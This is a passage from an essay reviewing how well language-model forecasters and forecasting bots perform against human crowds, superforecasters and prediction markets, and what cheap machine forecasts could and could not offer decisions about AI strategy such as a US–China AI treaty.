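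Two studies of other tasks also found little benefit in asking one model repeatedly. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models use photographs to estimate the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products. For the weights, they also queried each model 15 times at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The extra randomness brought no significant benefit, and the repeated queries cost more. The median of one answer from each model at temperature zero worked at least as well, and it beat 68% of individual guesses on average.

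That 68% doesn't apply to probability forecasts. Guesses of a weight can fall on both sides of the truth. For one photograph, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so their errors partly cancelled. The outcome of a yes/no question is 0 or 1, so all forecasts err in the same direction, and the median can't beat more than about half of them on a single question.

Csaszar and colleagues had four models rank start-up projects by how much money they would raise, and repeated the task ten times with each model. Pooling each model's ten runs helped three of the models slightly and hurt the fourth, and the average change was close to zero. Pooling repeated runs can cancel random variation in a model's answers, but it can't remove errors the model makes consistently.

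### When the plain mean is worse than a coin

Douven tested a crowd of models that had little information about each question. The 15 models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the questions came from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models had no web search, and each prompt contained a one-sentence statement and a date, without the background and resolution criteria that the models in the 2024 study received.

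On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the plain mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than answering 50% every time. Each of the 15 models also did worse than that baseline, so pooling did not cause the poor results. The mean did no better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened. It probably beat the median because disagreement pulls a mean towards 50%, which improves the score when forecasts are this uninformative.

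Douven then used 160 older questions to train two methods of combining the models' forecasts. A logistic regression, which gives each model a positive or negative weight, scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, and a small neural network scored 0.264. He argues that the regression worked by exploiting differences between the models' errors. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accurate models did not. But with only 15 models, that correlation is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07).

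Most of the regression's improvement over the plain mean can be explained by caution, meaning forecasts closer to 50%. The regression improved on the mean by 0.072, but always answering 50%, without using the models, would have improved on it by 0.063. Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts and scores 0.243, almost as good as the regression. Its forecasts always lie between 27% and 73%. Caution doesn't explain the whole improvement, though, because given one event that happened and one that didn't, the regression assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain mean.

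The models also scored much worse than the market. On a larger set of 208 questions, including ones whose answers the models might have seen in training, their mean scored 0.266. The market's prices in August 2025, the latest training cutoff of any model, scored 0.132. Matching the dates is meant to make the comparison fair, but about three quarters of the questions had already resolved by then, so the market's figure for those is a closing price. The three GPT-5 models allow a better comparison because only 27 of the questions had resolved by their cutoff of September 2024. They scored between 0.33 and 0.35, and the market scored 0.20.

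In 2024 the LLM crowd roughly tied with the human crowd. Douven explains the contrast by describing the earlier human crowd as volunteers who forecast once, simultaneously and without interacting, but they could revise their forecasts and, on about half of the questions, could already see the crowd's view. Douven is right that the human medians were taken early, and a market price after months of trading is harder to beat. But the models' scores also differ, at 0.20 in 2024 and 0.31 on his uncontaminated questions, and the human crowd can't explain that difference. The missing background text and a different mix of questions are more likely reasons than a decline in the models.

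### Knowing the best model in advance

If one model is much better than the rest, averaging its forecasts with theirs usually reduces accuracy. Csaszar and colleagues found this with 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model read anonymous summaries and judged which project in each pair would raise more, 870 comparisons in all. The researchers ranked the projects by their number of wins and, once fundraising had closed, correlated this ranking with the money raised. The correlation was 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.69 for an ensemble of the three best models. Ensembles that included weaker models did worse still. Of all the two-model ensembles they tried, only Gemini with GPT-5 Mini did better than Gemini alone, at 0.77, and the difference was not significant.

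They conclude that choosing the best model is better than averaging, but they knew which model was best only after the results were in. On a second set of 26 projects, GPT-5-high reached 0.69 and Gemini 0.63, and the models' rankings on the two sets were only moderately correlated (0.54). Rankings also shifted when Douven removed questions that might have been contaminated, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from second place to ninth. A good record on old questions can therefore be a poor guide to performance on new ones. A fair comparison would choose both the single model and the ensemble on one set of questions, then score them on another.

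## Automated forecasters since 2024 and their use for AI strategy

Metaculus follows this rule in its tournaments for forecasting bots, now called FutureEval. A forecasting bot is a program that combines one or more language models with web search, prompts and pooling to answer questions without human help. Metaculus picks the ten bots that score best on one set of questions and pools their forecasts on another set. It then compares this pooled forecast with that of ten people with excellent records on the platform, whom it calls Pros.

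### Ten bots against ten professionals

On a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{f_{\text{bots}}}{f_{\text{Pros}}},$$

where each *f* is a team's probability of Yes. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the bots average −20, they typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did, for example 66% where the Pros gave 80%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for all six comparisons, and the last column here converts them in this way:

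| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% interval of about six points on either side of the score, which is wider than the spring interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The summer score is therefore not stronger evidence of parity, even though it is closer to zero.

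In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly matched them overall because many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead on numeric questions (3.47) and behind on yes/no questions (−2.51), the only kind in the 2024 study, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Four of the ten Pros outscored every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Adding too many bots made the team worse, because a median forecast is still poor when most of the members are weak. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the top ten had done in 2024. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams did worse.

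Unlike most of the twelve models in the 2024 study, these bots can search the web. Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots, which generally search for news, answer the same prompt five times and pool the answers. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question. The Pros had more time than the bots, three days per question against 90 minutes, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

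### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench is the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

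The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters by repeatedly resampling the questions to see how much the scores varied by chance. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. As in the 2024 study, these results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute says its results fit parity better than superiority. It also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable each year because the superforecasters last took part in 2024.

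Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another objection is that the systems may add little to the market prices they receive. Every market question on ForecastBench comes with a price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entrants and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, that none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have counted as beating the market if it had been the only entrant tested (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

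The test compared the 442 with the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as doing worse than the older price shown in their prompts. The later price was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so an entrant that copied the older one would have looked worse than the market. Dominus also gives a fairer count, in which 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price they were shown, though this does not account for luck.

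The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right comparison because tournament systems have tools. This defends the scoring rule but does not affect the main finding. Dominus credits the institute with disclosing that seeing prices is an advantage. Dominus's main objection is to how other people repeat the parity claim.

Simple models forecast much better when they are given market prices, but few questions about AI strategy have an active market. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models with and without prices, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Specialised bots do far more research than these models, but Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions and, by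 its own account, "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

### What cheap forecasts would allow

AI strategy here means the decisions that laboratories, governments and funders make about AI's course, such as how long to test a model before releasing it. People already make implicit forecasts when they make these decisions, and the case for using automated forecasters is largely that explicit forecasts have become cheap. Schoenegger and colleagues estimated that each forecast cost about $1. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), paid $8 to ask FutureSearch's system whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

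Alexander contrasts this with hiring a team of superforecasters, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do it, for a few important questions. With a machine, he writes, "you can absolutely do that as part of your normal news-reading process". Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the twelve-model study whose earlier research made superforecasters famous, told Knowledge at Wharton that the aim is "making predictions smarter, faster, and more accessible", not replacing people. He added that the models in the study had yet to beat superforecasters.

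A single probability is often of little use to someone making a decision. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so, and must compare many alternatives. Human teams are usually too slow and expensive for that. A laboratory could instead have a bot estimate the chance of a serious security breach under each of ten release plans and update the estimates every week. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but a year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people.

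Some institutions already publish machine forecasts. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, lists probabilities from three AI systems alongside those from experts and Metaculus users. It also publishes each system's reasoning and keeps resolved and annulled questions visible, which lets readers check the record.

### Distant events and untested policies

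The tournaments measure forecasting skill over months. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. Typical ones were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by March. Despite his enthusiasm, Alexander doubts that this record carries over to long-term, society-wide or very strange events.

He had a personal reason to consider this, because he had asked two AI systems to estimate the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic monitoring of data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%, although his own movement was putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He remained hopeful because he thought the question lay outside what the systems are good at, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views.

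Alexander's excuse is partly right, because short-term scores can't show which of the two systems to believe. If there is no treaty, their Brier scores on the question will differ by only 0.0004, even though one forecast makes the project look more than twice as promising to a funder as the other does. He also points out that AI experts have forecast AI's progress better than superforecasters have. That is a weaker defence, because being right about the speed of AI research isn't evidence of skill at predicting diplomacy.

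Strategy also depends on what a policy would *cause*, and an ordinary conditional forecast can mislead about this even when it is accurate. Suppose that governments tend to require safety tests once they are alarmed:

| Conditions | Chance of these conditions | Chance that governments require tests | Accident risk without tests | Accident risk with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
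| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Tests reduce the risk of an accident whether or not conditions are alarming, but governments are more likely to require them when conditions are alarming. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore put the chance of an accident at 21% if governments require tests and about 7% if they don't. A minister who compared those two numbers would wrongly conclude that tests increase the risk.

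Prediction markets have trouble estimating causal effects because traders are paid according to what happens. Alexander thinks AI systems can do better, since a user can ask them for the causal effect directly, and FutureSearch added such a feature after reading his draft. But he concedes that there is no sure way to grade the answers, because governments will either require the tests or not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

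Someone also has to choose the questions, and accurate answers are of little help if the most important question is left out. Good Judgment collects topics from decision makers, and it criticizes ForecastBench for including market questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Language models can now write questions too, which would help a funder who wants hundreds of them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tested models on machine-written questions and found that they gave average probabilities of 37–42%, though only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Schoenegger and colleagues found the same bias towards Yes in 2023.

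If thousands of people consult the same few models, they will make the same mistakes. Spiro found that the errors of three older models were strongly correlated, and today's bots are not very independent either. Among bot makers outside Metaculus who answered Metaculus' spring survey, the ten with the best results all used recent GPT-5 models from OpenAI, and nine used the same version, GPT-5.4. A flaw in that version could affect most of the leading bots at once, whereas other forecasters may still be right when a well-known human forecaster is wrong. This risk is a drawback of something Alexander considers an advantage, that an AI forecaster is a standard product everyone can cite.

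He would handle disagreements between AI systems with a prediction market in which they bet against one another. The market would expose errors that one system makes and others don't. An error they all share would remain until someone with different information, perhaps a person, bet against them.

Forecasts can also influence the events they describe. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this feedback among the problems that need new methods. If donors abandoned the treaty because every bot gave it a 1% chance, the treaty would become less likely, and the bots would look accurate.

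Forecasters also disagree about how much better the bots could become. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and people are already near that limit. The near-ties of 2026 are consistent with their view, but also with a steady rise that happened to reach the human level that year. Alexander expects the next two years to settle the question.

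### Forecasts about AI itself

The best evidence for using bots in AI strategy would be their scores on questions about AI. FutureEval includes such questions, such as whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was). But Metaculus breaks down its spring results by question type, not by topic, so they don't show whether bots did better or worse on AI than on other topics.

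Two studies test narrower skills. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked models which of two AI research ideas would score higher on a benchmark, using a set of 11,488 pairs. Extra training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 20% to 77%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the untrained model may often have failed to give a usable answer, and it is fairer to compare the 77% with 50% than with 20%. This is a long way from predicting the course of the field, but it is still useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments to run first.

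*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a miss in the other direction. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered Yes when asked whether any system would score above 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025. Its reasoning cited scores around 85% and rapid progress. One miss is weak evidence, particularly because the model had rated the event only more likely than not. The miss was also partly a failure to look up the answer, since the date had already passed and the model had unrestricted web search.

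Human forecasters have a longer record on AI than automated ones, and most of them underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, many people accused him of believing the companies' hype, but the progress he projected for the end of 2026 also turned out to be too slow.

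Matching superforecasters is less useful on questions about AI, where they have been one of the least accurate groups. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots may push them towards the same mistake of expecting too little change, since it advises them to favour the status quo. This is good advice for most tournament questions, but AI has recently been an exception.

Correcting for this by believing the fastest forecast available would be a mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd's result also rests on fewer independent observations than it seems to, because a single surprise about the speed of AI research can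 make dozens of forecasts wrong in the same direction.

### The treaty question in parts

Suppose that a funder is deciding in December 2026 whether to support work on the treaty that Alexander asked about. Bots can help with some parts of that decision, and their answers to some of those parts can be scored within a year:

| Part of the question | Can it be scored by December 2027? |
|---|---|
| Will the two governments announce formal talks on limiting AI by then? | Yes |
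| Will an independent team publish a test that detects a hidden AI training run in a working data centre by then? | Yes |
| If talks begin, will both sides agree on a method of verification? | Probably not, and never if there are no talks |
| If they agree on a method, will they sign? | Probably not, for the same reason |
| How much would the grant raise the chance of a treaty? | No, because the funder either makes the grant or doesn't |
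| Would the treaty make a catastrophe less likely? | No, because the world will either have the treaty or not |

For simplicity, assume that a treaty is possible only if talks begin by December 2027. If a bot gives a 20% chance that talks begin by then, a 40% chance that those talks produce agreement on verification, and a 20% chance that a treaty is signed after that, the chance of a treaty is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6%. These numbers are invented, but the result falls between the two answers that Alexander received, 1% and 2.2%. The funder can also ask other bots for the same three numbers and see which step they disagree about, which the final probabilities alone would not show.

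If the governments announce talks, the estimate rises to 8%. The funder can also score the bot's forecasts on this and dozens of similar questions about AI diplomacy, and use the results to decide how much to trust its other estimates. Even a good record on those questions would be only indirect evidence about whether the treaty would hold or make anyone safer. The funder can ask a bot to explain its estimate of the grant's effect and check each step of the reasoning, but no outcome will show whether that estimate was right.
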